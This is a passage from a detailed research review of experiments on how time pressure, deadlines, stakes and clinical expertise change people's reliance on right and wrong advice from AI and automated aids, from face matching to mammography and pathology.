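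Time pressure mainly led people to miss weapons. Their accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 points on bags without one. Rieger and colleagues conclude that people demanded more evidence before reporting a threat. The task's rules may have contributed, because running out of time counted as judging the bag safe. In some real queues, too, a case that nobody flags goes through.

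### Matching faces in two, five or ten seconds

Of these experiments, the one in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) is the most informative about wrong advice. The researchers asked 129 people in the United States to decide whether two photographs of faces showed the same person. Border officers do this when they check passports, sometimes with the help of facial recognition software. People find this surprisingly hard, getting 20% to 30% of pairs wrong in standard tests with unfamiliar faces.

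Each participant judged 78 pairs of faces, 26 each at viewing times of 2, 5 and 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, the participant answered "same" or "different" and rated that answer as a guess, probable or definite. The screen then showed the participant's answer alongside that of a simulated facial recognition system, and the participant gave a final answer. Response time was unlimited, but the faces didn't come back, so participants couldn't check the system's answer against the photographs and had to choose between it and their own impression.

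A real system had answered correctly on every pair, so the researchers created errors by reversing its answer on six pairs that were relatively close calls for it, two at each time limit. This made the system's answers right on 92.3% of pairs, and the researchers told participants that figure.

Final answers were correct 77.6% of the time with a 2-second viewing limit, 79.3% with 5 seconds and 79.8% with 10. The averages that Hua and colleagues report imply that first answers, given before the system's advice, were correct 62.8%, 65.5% and 67.6% of the time. The advice therefore added about 15 percentage points to accuracy at the shortest limit and 12 at the longest. Shortening the limit from 10 seconds to 2 lowered the accuracy of first answers by about 5 points and of final answers by about 2.

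The 10-second condition put people under little pressure, since people in other experiments usually decided in 5 or 6 seconds when they had no time limit. This helps explain why final accuracy was so similar at 5 and 10 seconds.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with easier faces, showed the same pattern but no statistically significant effects, despite a large sample. They suspect that people were already too accurate without help for the advice to make much difference. This is plausible and matches Tunstall and Rice's finding about easy targets. But it also means that the effect of haste doesn't appear reliably in every version of the task.

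### More reliance, or more disagreement?

Participants changed their answer from "same" to "different", or the reverse, on 17.7% of pairs at 2 seconds, 17.0% at 5 and 14.8% at 10. Almost all the changes were toward the system's answer. The difference between 2 and 10 seconds is statistically significant, and Hua and colleagues treat it as evidence that time pressure increased reliance.

But people can switch to the system's answer only if their first answer was different. Because the system was usually right and hurried people made more mistakes, hurried people disagreed with it more often. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion. Their published figures allow an estimate of how much of the extra switching is explained by these extra disagreements.

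By a calculation that isn't in their paper, a typical participant at 2 seconds changed her answer on 49% of the pairs where she first disagreed with the system. The reported counts imply that people's first answers were right on about 45% of the pairs that the system got wrong, or 0.9 of the two pairs at each time limit. At 2 seconds, the typical participant got 16.3 of the 26 pairs right at first. If 0.9 of those were pairs that the system got wrong, the other 15.4 were among the 24 it got right. She therefore disagreed with it on the remaining 8.6 of those 24, plus the 0.9, or 9.5 pairs in total, and she changed her answer on 4.6 of them.

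At 10 seconds, the same steps give 8.2 disagreements and 3.8 changes, or 47%.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct (calculated) | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answer correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Changed their answer | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| First answer differed from the system's (calculated) | 36% | 34% | 32% |
| Changed their answer, as a share of disagreements (calculated) | 49% | 50% | 47% |

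On this estimate, about three quarters of the extra switching at 2 seconds came from more frequent disagreement with the system, and a quarter from a greater willingness to switch when they disagreed. The split depends on the 45% figure, which may have varied with the time limit. If people did better on those pairs when they had longer to look, the switch rate given disagreement at 10 seconds could be closer to 45%, and extra disagreement would explain only about half of the extra switching. Either way, people switched to the system's answer in roughly half of their disagreements, and cutting the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2 changed that only slightly.

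In other experiments that measure reliance by how often people change their answers, anything that makes people worse at the task will seem to make them more reliant, even if they respond to each disagreement with the AI as before.

### Right and wrong switches

Nearly all the extra switches at 2 seconds were from wrong answers to right ones. With only two possible answers, every switch either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the number of switches and the gain in accuracy determine how many there were of each kind. At 2 seconds, people corrected a mistake on about 16.3% of pairs and created one on 1.5%. At 10 seconds, they corrected a mistake on 13.5% and created one on 1.3%.

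Participants deserve only a little credit for this, because the system was right on 12 of every 13 pairs and almost any switch toward it was likely to help. By a similar calculation, people who disagreed with the system switched to its answer about 49% of the time when it was right and 40% when it was wrong. They were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, which isn't surprising since the faces had already disappeared.

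People used their own confidence to decide whether to switch to the system's answer. When the system was right, they switched on 30% of the pairs where they had guessed and 6.7% of those where they had been "definitely" sure. When it was wrong, the figures were 33% and 6.7%. Their confidence was somewhat informative, since "definite" first answers were right 73.9% of the time and guesses 57.1%. But even their definite answers were much less accurate than the system's, and they could not look again, so they would have done best to accept its answer every time.

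Participants' final accuracy was well below the system's 92.3% at every time limit. At 2 seconds, a typical participant got nearly six of the 26 final answers wrong. Even if two of those came from accepting the system's errors, nearly four must have come from rejecting its correct advice. Underreliance caused more errors than overreliance here, although all participants knew how accurate the system was.

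Other experiments suggest that this is common. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) compared 127 people's use of a diagnostic aid with the best possible strategy. They fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they didn't increase their reliance on it enough. Time pressure also makes a task harder. If people respond to it as they do to other kinds of difficulty, they may rely on a good aid more than before but still far too little.

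### Do hurried people let more errors through?

Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors under time pressure, but found no significant increase. On pairs that the system got wrong, the advice lowered accuracy by 44% of its starting value at the 2-second limit, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. These figures slightly favor the prediction, but there were only two such pairs per limit, so the experiment had little chance of confirming or refuting it.

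Hurried people did worse on these pairs across their first and final answers combined. Some had already made the same mistake as the system, so no disagreement alerted them to it. A warning not to trust the system would do little to help an officer who had independently reached the same wrong answer.

People also follow wrong advice when they have plenty of time. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, set no time limit in a face-matching experiment with 94 people. When they told participants that the AI was 95% accurate, participants' odds of answering correctly were about 86% lower on pairs the AI got wrong than on pairs it got right. Pairs that an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people, which could explain some of that gap.

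Some evidence from other tasks suggests that haste makes it harder to catch an aid's errors. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft found that people choosing uninhabited vehicles for missions detected fewer errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25, according to Salatino and colleagues. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists' average reliance on an AI's estimates rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, but this average doesn't separate reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice.

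The effect on reliance also depends on which part of the decision researchers shorten. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* describes an earlier study that separated the time people had to look before their first answer from the time they had to revise it after seeing the advice. Less time to look did not consistently increase reliance, while less time to revise usually reduced it, perhaps because people who were short of time kept their first answer. The face-matching experiment shortened only the time to look.

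### Soldiers, stakes and longer advice

The researchers in these experiments set the viewing time, so they could attribute differences in behavior to it. They couldn't easily separate the effects of time and difficulty using hospital records, because radiologists choose to spend longer on difficult scans. Hua and colleagues' comparison was especially clean because each participant worked at all three time limits and the researchers rotated the sets of faces among those limits.

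The drawback of that control is that participants' answers had few consequences. Hua's participants were members of the public who earned a small payment, and Rieger's were novices who received course credit or nine euros. A border officer who wrongly detains a traveler is held accountable for the mistake, which might make her check more carefully or hesitate more to contradict the system.

In a setting closer to professional work, Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios the right choice was clear, while in others attacking would put civilians or infrastructure at risk and holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from an AI.

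Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly didn't, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. The researchers report no effect of time pressure or AI advice on these percentages. However, participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had AI advice and when time pressure was high. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average responsibility rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and 71 under high time pressure and 73 under low.

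Salatino and colleagues link the effect of time pressure on people's sense of responsibility to overreliance, but a person can feel less responsible without following more advice. The percentage of attacks is a poor measure of reliance too. If an AI recommended attacking in half of the scenarios and holding back in the other half, people could follow it much more closely without attacking more often overall. The participants were soldiers, but they knew that nobody would die.

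The advice in the luggage and face-matching experiments was also very short, either a colored circle with a few words or a single "same" or "different". People can take that in at a glance, even with only 2 seconds to look at the evidence. The results may not apply to a chatbot that gives several paragraphs of reasons with its recommendation, because reading the reasons leaves less time to check the recommendation.

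## Experiments that add workload, stakes or deadlines

The experiments with limited viewing time put people under pressure by showing them the evidence only briefly, but in most jobs the pressure comes from a queue of work, a deadline or the consequences of a mistake.

### A queue of customers

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) had participants recommend jokes to simulated customers. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* For each customer, participants saw the customer's ratings of four jokes and picked one of eight others to recommend. Some participants got advice from a good algorithm, some from a worse one, and some got none. One click on a button revealed and selected the algorithm's choice, but participants could change it before submitting.

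Snyder and colleagues gave some participants a light queue of customers and others a heavy one. They told one heavy-queue group that a new customer would arrive every 8 seconds on average, in five rounds of five minutes each. Participants earned more when customers liked the jokes and when customers received them quickly, counting time in line.

In the simple checking model, a longer queue raises c, the cost of a check. A participant who takes 12 seconds per customer while a new one arrives every 8 seconds will serve 25 in a round and leave about a dozen waiting, for whom she earns nothing. Each extra second she spends on one customer also makes everyone behind wait a second longer.

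Participants used the algorithm's advice more when the queue was heavy, and also when the algorithm was better. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one made better recommendations and those with the worse one made slightly worse recommendations. Participants served customers faster than people without an algorithm only when they had both the heavy queue and the better algorithm, although working faster would have earned them more in every group.

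Following advice doesn't save time if people still deliberate over it. Suppose a participant needs 12 seconds to choose a joke herself and 3 seconds to click the button for the algorithm's joke and submit it. If she clicks straight away, she saves 9 seconds. If she first picks her own joke and then spends 5 seconds comparing it with the algorithm's, she takes 20 seconds. The customer gets the algorithm's joke either way, so both decisions would score the same on a measure of reliance.

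Participants with the heavy queue and the better algorithm were quicker than the other groups when they used the advice. They worked especially fast in the later rounds, as they came to accept it by default. Snyder told the University of Michigan that "workers have to trust an algorithm to take its advice quickly". Whether an employer should want such quick acceptance depends on what deliberation achieves. Participants with the worse algorithm did worse than people without one, so their deliberation wasn't enough to filter out the bad recommendations.

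Busy participants may have relied more on the algorithm partly because they learned to trust it as they worked, and not only because they were rushed. In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) found that the effect of a heavy queue grew over time, because serving more customers gave people more experience of the algorithm and more feedback about it. Describing the algorithm's benefits to participants also increased reliance. A busy radiologist likewise sees more of her AI's output than a colleague with fewer cases, but she may wait months to find out whether it was right, while the joke recommenders saw their earnings from each customer right away.

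### Deductions and deadlines

A joke isn't right or wrong, so the queue experiment can't show how often people accepted wrong advice. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, measured right and wrong advice separately. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes:

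- a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer
- the same bonus, with a deduction of 80 cents for each wrong answer
- the same bonus, but only for correct answers given within 30 seconds

One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI, and a third got a short explanation written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT was simply given the AI's answer and asked to justify it, so it could have argued just as easily for the opposite answer.

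Haduong and Smith counted how often people switched answers when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. The table shows whether people accepted correct and incorrect advice more or less often than they did with the plain bonus. Asterisks mark the statistically significant changes.

| Explanation | Right advice, with deduction | Wrong advice, with deduction | Right advice, with time limit | Wrong advice, with time limit |
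|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | More | Little change | More |
| Highlighted words | More | Little change | Less | More |
| Written by ChatGPT | Less | More* | Less* | More* |

The time limit led people to accept more wrong advice in all three groups, though the change was significant only in the ChatGPT group. In the two groups with explanations, people also accepted less of the AI's right advice, which suggests that hurried people got worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that stressed participants relied more on the AI. Some clearly did, including one who wrote that they "just went with it" in the timed reviews, but greater reliance alone would have led people to accept more right advice too.

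With only the plain bonus, the ChatGPT group made better use of right and wrong advice than people who saw no explanation, perhaps because ChatGPT's arguments for wrong answers were less convincing. Both kinds of pressure removed this advantage; an explanation can help only if people take the time to read and judge it.

Most participants didn't need to rush. They took about 30 seconds per review without a limit but only about 20 with a 30-second limit, so some of the harm came from how they reacted to the timer.

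Money, by contrast, slowed people down. The deduction raised the difference between a right answer and a wrong one from 50 cents to $1.30. Participants spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The checking model may explain why. The deduction raised the loss that a check could prevent, but extra care rarely helps because people can barely spot fake hotel reviews. In earlier tests, they were right about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

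For the same reason, the results may not apply to people who know their task well. The AI also gave unusually poor advice. Haduong and Smith chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, and anyone who worked that out would have ignored the advice.

Participants who rated the AI as more trustworthy switched to its answer less often, whether it was right or wrong, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so they may have trusted the AI more because it had agreed with them, which would also have left them less reason to switch.

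Financial incentives have had mixed effects in other studies too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an accuracy bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1% on the cases that the AI got wrong, but it didn't stop overreliance among people who saw the AI's judgments. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for advice less often when money was at stake.

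### Ninety seconds to change a plan

Unlike the hotel-review experiment, which showed people the AI's advice whether they wanted it or not, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied a system that people had to ask for help. Their participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to assign missiles to missions in a simulated military strike. Participants could make the assignments one by one or have the computer produce a plan. The researchers told them that the computer's plan would obey the basic rules but probably wouldn't be the best one.

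Each participant completed two scenarios. In one, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds that a participant used the computer at least once were about twice as high in that scenario. For example, if half would have used it without the new orders, two thirds would have used it with them. The analysis covered only 16 people, so the true effect could be anything from a slight increase to more than a tripling of the odds.

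Neither participants' performance nor their patterns of browsing, comparing and matching missiles changed significantly. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the computer's help may have made up for the lost time, or that the pressure was too mild to hurt performance. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a real change.

The new orders made the old plan obsolete and left little time to replace it. Someone who has to start again has a reason to ask for a ready-made plan even with plenty of time. The researchers showed that the two scenarios were similar up to the new orders, but they had no scenario in which the orders changed and there was still plenty of time. The increase could therefore be partly a response to the extra work.

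Participants' comments afterwards help to explain the small effect. Several realized later that they should have used the computer after the orders changed, but they had felt too pressed to think of it at the time. A sudden deadline can leave people with too little attention to switch to an unfamiliar tool.

Others had refused to use the computer because they didn't know how its algorithm worked and thought they could do better themselves. Most also said that learning about it wasn't worth the effort. Their skepticism led them to reject the computer's plans without checking them. The researchers' impression, which they did not measure, was that these people struggled most when the orders changed. The best performer under pressure trusted the algorithm, accepted its plan as good enough and then improved it by changing a pair of missiles, which was much less work than building a plan from nothing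 in 90 seconds.

People can also neglect checking without deciding to. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), an observational account of teams using AI tools against a deadline, reports that the first thing people put off was reading the output closely enough to catch a wrong claim. About half an hour in, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment because it couldn't have recovered from a mistake at that stage. The observers' records were too incomplete to show how much unchecked material the teams ended up using.

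### Soldiers and students who didn't change their decisions

In Salatino and colleagues' drone experiment, neither the AI nor having 4 seconds to decide instead of 15 had any reported effect on how often soldiers attacked. The researchers had expected the soldiers to rely more on the AI when they had less time, and this reliance to influence their moral decisions.

This was a weak test. Judging by the test statistics, the analysis of attacks covered only about 28 of the 36 participants. The researchers don't report how often participants agreed with the AI, although the first half of their hypothesis was about that. The AI gave its recommendation after participants had reviewed the scenario, so those with 4 seconds had very little time to take it in. Time pressure lowered participants' sense of responsibility most noticeably in the morally difficult scenarios, but even there the average rating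 fell only from 73.8 to 70.3.

A student experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands measured agreement directly and also found no effect. Voorter (2026), in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, had 71 people play a trust game. On each turn they saw a summary of another player's last three moves and decided whether to trust that player with money. They also saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT or another participant. They had no time limit in the first half of the game and saw a timer on the screen in the second half.

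Participants followed the advice about 41% or 42% of the time in every condition, with or without the timer and regardless of who had supposedly given it. Given the margin of error, the timer could still have raised or lowered the odds of following advice by roughly a quarter, but a doubling like the one in the strike-planning experiment would be hard to reconcile with these results.

The timed half always came second, so growing familiarity with the game could have hidden an effect of the timer. Participants also had to wait about two seconds after the advice appeared before they could answer, which gave even hurried people a moment to consider it. They had no right answer to check the advice against, since the outcome depended on what a stranger would do. Voorter notes that Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2025 that time pressure made people more likely to take an AI's advice.

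Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) have not yet posted results from a larger experiment on deadlines and money, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They plan to have 400 people count objects in images, with advice from an AI that is right two thirds of the time. When they last updated the registration, on September 15, 2026, they expected to collect data until October 7.

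A correct count earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents depending on the group. Someone who always follows the AI would average 12.5 cents per image with the smallest penalty and about 4 cents with the largest. The software records separately whether participants look at the AI's count and whether they use a button to fill it in, so the researchers will be able to tell people who never consult the AI from those who consult it and then reject its answer. Despite the title, the researchers vary only the penalty, not the time limit, so the trial won't show how time pressure affects reliance on the AI.

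### When pressure goes with more reliance

Pressure increased the use of advice most clearly where accepting it saved people work. With one click, the participants recommending jokes could avoid comparing eight jokes, and those planning strikes could avoid matching missiles one at a time. Following the advice saved very little work for the soldiers, who had already reviewed the scenario when the AI's recommendation arrived, or for the students in the trust game, who had only three moves to consider.

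The face-matching experiment fits this pattern. Its participants gave their own answers before they saw the system's, and shortening the viewing time barely changed how often they switched when they disagreed with it. But saving work doesn't seem to be enough to make hurried people rely more on advice. The aid in the luggage experiment could have spared people a search, yet hurried people showed no clear sign of relying on it more. This may be because the aid was only moderately reliable. The people recommending jokes also relied more on the better of their two algorithms.

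In the hotel-review experiment, raising the stakes with a deduction made people slower, but the effect on their reliance varied with the kind of explanation they saw.

These experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied how much work the advice saved while keeping everything else the same. If the pattern holds, a radiologist with a long queue will be more tempted to rely on a "normal" tag she sees before reading a scan than on a second opinion that arrives after she has written her own.

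## Experiments with clinicians

The people who recommended jokes and judged hotel reviews had little skill to help them evaluate the advice they received. A radiologist has years of training, which should help her notice when an AI is wrong. Experiments with doctors suggest that experience only partly protects them from bad advice. The effect of time pressure on that protection is less clear, because researchers have rarely varied how much time clinicians had.

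### Planted errors in mammograms

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but according to *Augmentation or erosion?* the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

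When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced radiologists in particular, but in comments that TechTarget reported, he called it "surprising" that they also affected the highly experienced ones.

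The simulated AI made far more errors than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. Every rating came with a suggestion, so the study didn't measure how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made alone. Many users of a good system would start with ten right suggestions in a row, as these radiologists did, because an AI that is right 95% of the time gets its first ten answers right about 60% of the time.

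An AI can also do harm by failing to flag a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2026 eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast-screening program interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at those cases less often and for less time. This reduced search is unusually direct evidence of an error of omission. The researchers chose a test set with many AI errors, so the drop may differ in size in ordinary screening.

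AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated an AI's output on mammograms. Junior readers made biased decisions in 41.7% of the manipulated cases, but in 20.0% when they saw heatmaps of what had influenced the AI. Senior radiologists with heatmaps still made biased decisions in about one case in six, nearly as often as junior readers who had them.

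### Ear infections and a fictitious AI

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 Swedish family doctors, trainees and medical students, first on their own and then with advice. Participants saw photographs of 21 eardrums for 30 seconds each and decided whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected, a distinction that affects whether a child gets antibiotics. Immediately afterwards they judged the same photographs again in a new order, this time with probability scores for each diagnosis. The scores supposedly came from an AI, but one of the researchers had made them up. The scores favored the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

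Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the advice. On the three photographs with wrong advice, it fell from 41% to 25%.

The table breaks the results down by experience. The last two columns convert the researchers' published ratios into percentages. The ratio for automation bias, for instance, is the number of times people gave up a right answer after wrong advice divided by the number of times they kept it. A ratio of 1 means that people gave up half of their right answers.

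| Clinical experience | Right alone, on photographs with wrong advice | Right with the wrong advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Ended up wrong despite right advice, after a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 58% | 52% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 55% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 52% | 43% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 47% | 40% |

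The most experienced doctors gave up 47% of their right answers when the AI's suggestion was incorrect, which corresponds to a ratio for automation bias of 0.9. Their accuracy on these photographs fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than in any other group, although they also had more right answers to lose. Hedman and colleagues still write that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", apparently because the ratio was just below 1.

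The last column measures harmful rejection of good advice, which the researchers call detrimental algorithmic aversion and which also became less common with experience. The most experienced doctors corrected 60% of their mistakes when the advice was right and gave up 47% of their right answers when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Students corrected 48% of their mistakes but gave up 58% of their right answers. They did little better than chance on the three difficult photographs, so many of their right answers were probably guesses that they had no reason to defend.

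Those photographs are the experiment's main weakness. There were only three, and people found them harder even without advice, so different images could have changed the results considerably. Even so, general distrust of AI would have produced a different pattern, because a doctor who rejected more advice would have given up fewer right answers but also corrected fewer mistakes.

Experts don't always make good use of correct advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, although both were based on the same scan. If a shadow on the image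 has already made a radiologist suspicious, and the AI reacts to the same shadow, its agreement adds less evidence than she thinks.

### Doctors with a chatbot

Ear photographs allow only three answers, but a doctor diagnosing from a written case has to think of the possibilities herself, and a chatbot may suggest one she hadn't considered. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

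The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from the chatbot GPT-4o, along with conventional medical resources. Half of the physicians could see its original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). If the three cases with errors accounted for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*,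 so the flawed group's average includes some physicians who never saw a wrong recommendation.

The trial had no group that worked without the chatbot. The physicians with flawed recommendations got wrong advice on three cases where the others got good advice, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from wrong advice. An earlier trial suggests that access to a chatbot helps only a little. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this trial, published in 2024, in which Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If good advice helped as little in the later trial, wrong advice would account for most of the gap. But Goh's physicians hadn't taken the AI course, and physicians who know how to use a chatbot may get more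 from good advice.

Without an untrained group, the trial also can't show whether the course helped. It does show that physicians who had learned to evaluate AI output critically could still be misled when they had an average of more than twelve minutes per case.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested advice that arrived while physicians were still questioning the patient. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for physicians who didn't see it. The difference wasn't statistically significant. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the physicians who agreed with the AI's mistakes would have made them anyway.

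### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues' experiment on tumor-cell estimates compared clinicians' work with and without time pressure, which none of the experiments above did. The 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, assessed 20 images first without the AI and then with it. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The researchers varied which images were timed and whether the timed or untimed ones came first.

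The AI's mistakes were real, unlike the invented ones in the mammogram and eardrum experiments. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because it was trained on images from only one of the three collections the researchers used.

| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
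| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those negative consultations | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI reduced the average error by 1.8 points without the time limit and 3.1 points with it, so it may have helped hurried experts more, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. The experts relied on the AI more under the time limit. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

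Negative consultations, in which an expert changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, made up about 7% of cases with or without the time limit, but their average error was about 8 points larger with it. The error can grow while the share of cases stays the same because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 25% tumor cells, no matter how far. Suppose the true figure is 15%, an expert first estimates 20% and the AI's estimate is 40%. If she moves 48% of the way toward the AI's estimate, her final estimate is 29.6%, and if she moves 54% of the way, it is 30.8%. Either one counts as one negative consultation, but the second is further from the true figure.

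Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the errors were larger because experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. But the average increase in reliance is too small to explain this. In the example, it adds only 1.2 points. It could add 8 only if the expert's first estimate and the AI's were more than 130 points apart, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. Either reliance rose much more in these 19 cases than it did on average, or the cases differed in some other way. For example, experts in a hurry may have followed the AI on images where its estimate was further from the truth.

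The difference could also be chance, and Rosbach and colleagues report these figures as descriptive only. A rough calculation based on how much the errors varied gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points smaller under time pressure to 21 points larger. The finding on frequency is just as uncertain, because 19 cases out of 280 in each condition would also fit a true rise or fall of about 4 percentage points, and such a rise would be large compared with the starting rate of 7%. Both calculations treat the cases as independent, but each expert contributed several, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The increase in average reliance is better supported because it draws on nearly all the cases and was statistically significant.

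Larger errors don't always matter more to the patient. The 25% cutoff exists because the DNA test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumor cells. A pathologist who estimates 30% tumor cells in a sample that has 15% will send it for the test, just as she would if she had estimated 50%. The size of the error matters more when doctors use the percentage itself, for example to work out how much cancer remains after treatment.

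### Earlier estimates

The 7% rate falls within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reported in a 2012 review of earlier medical studies. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that automation bias is fairly stable across medical fields. But most of the earlier studies tested older kinds of software on yes-or-no decisions without images, such as whether to prescribe a drug.

The rate of negative consultations can also look low when people often give in to wrong advice, because its denominator includes every case, even those where the advice was right. In the ear-infection experiment, people made 174 negative consultations in 5,439 answers, a rate of 3%. But in the 322 cases where they had the right answer and the advice was wrong, they gave up their answer 54% of the time.

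Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies of older decision aids in areas such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs. According to Rosbach and colleagues, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who make 20 wrong decisions in 100 cases when working alone would make about 25 with wrong advice. Wrong advice had almost the same relative effect in the ear-infection experiment, where it raised the error rate from 59% to 75%. The most experienced doctors' error rate rose from 44% to 64%. That relative increase, 45%, was larger largely because they had made fewer errors to begin with.

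### Does haste remove the protection?

The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants into four bands by experience, from under five years to more than 15, and average reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up. The time limit raised reliance by about the same amount. If the two effects add, a hurried pathologist with more than 15 years of experience would still rely on the AI less than an unhurried one with under five.

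The researchers didn't test whether the time limit affected experienced pathologists more than others, and only two of the 28 participants had under five years of experience. Experienced pathologists may recognize patterns at a glance and so depend less on time, or their advantage may come from careful checking, in which case a time limit would remove it.

Lower reliance on the AI is not necessarily protective, as Rosbach and colleagues point out. The AI was very accurate on half of the images, so pathologists who relied on it less would have missed some of that benefit. In the ear-infection experiment, by contrast, experienced doctors used right advice more and wrong advice less. To find out whether haste removes that ability, researchers would have to give experienced and inexperienced clinicians plenty of right and wrong advice, with and without time pressure.

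A countdown also doesn't fully reproduce the pressure of a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens waiting. Research on workload doesn't fill this gap. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) reviewed 21 studies, none of which directly measured the effort of checking an AI's output or excessive trust in it.

### What time to check is worth

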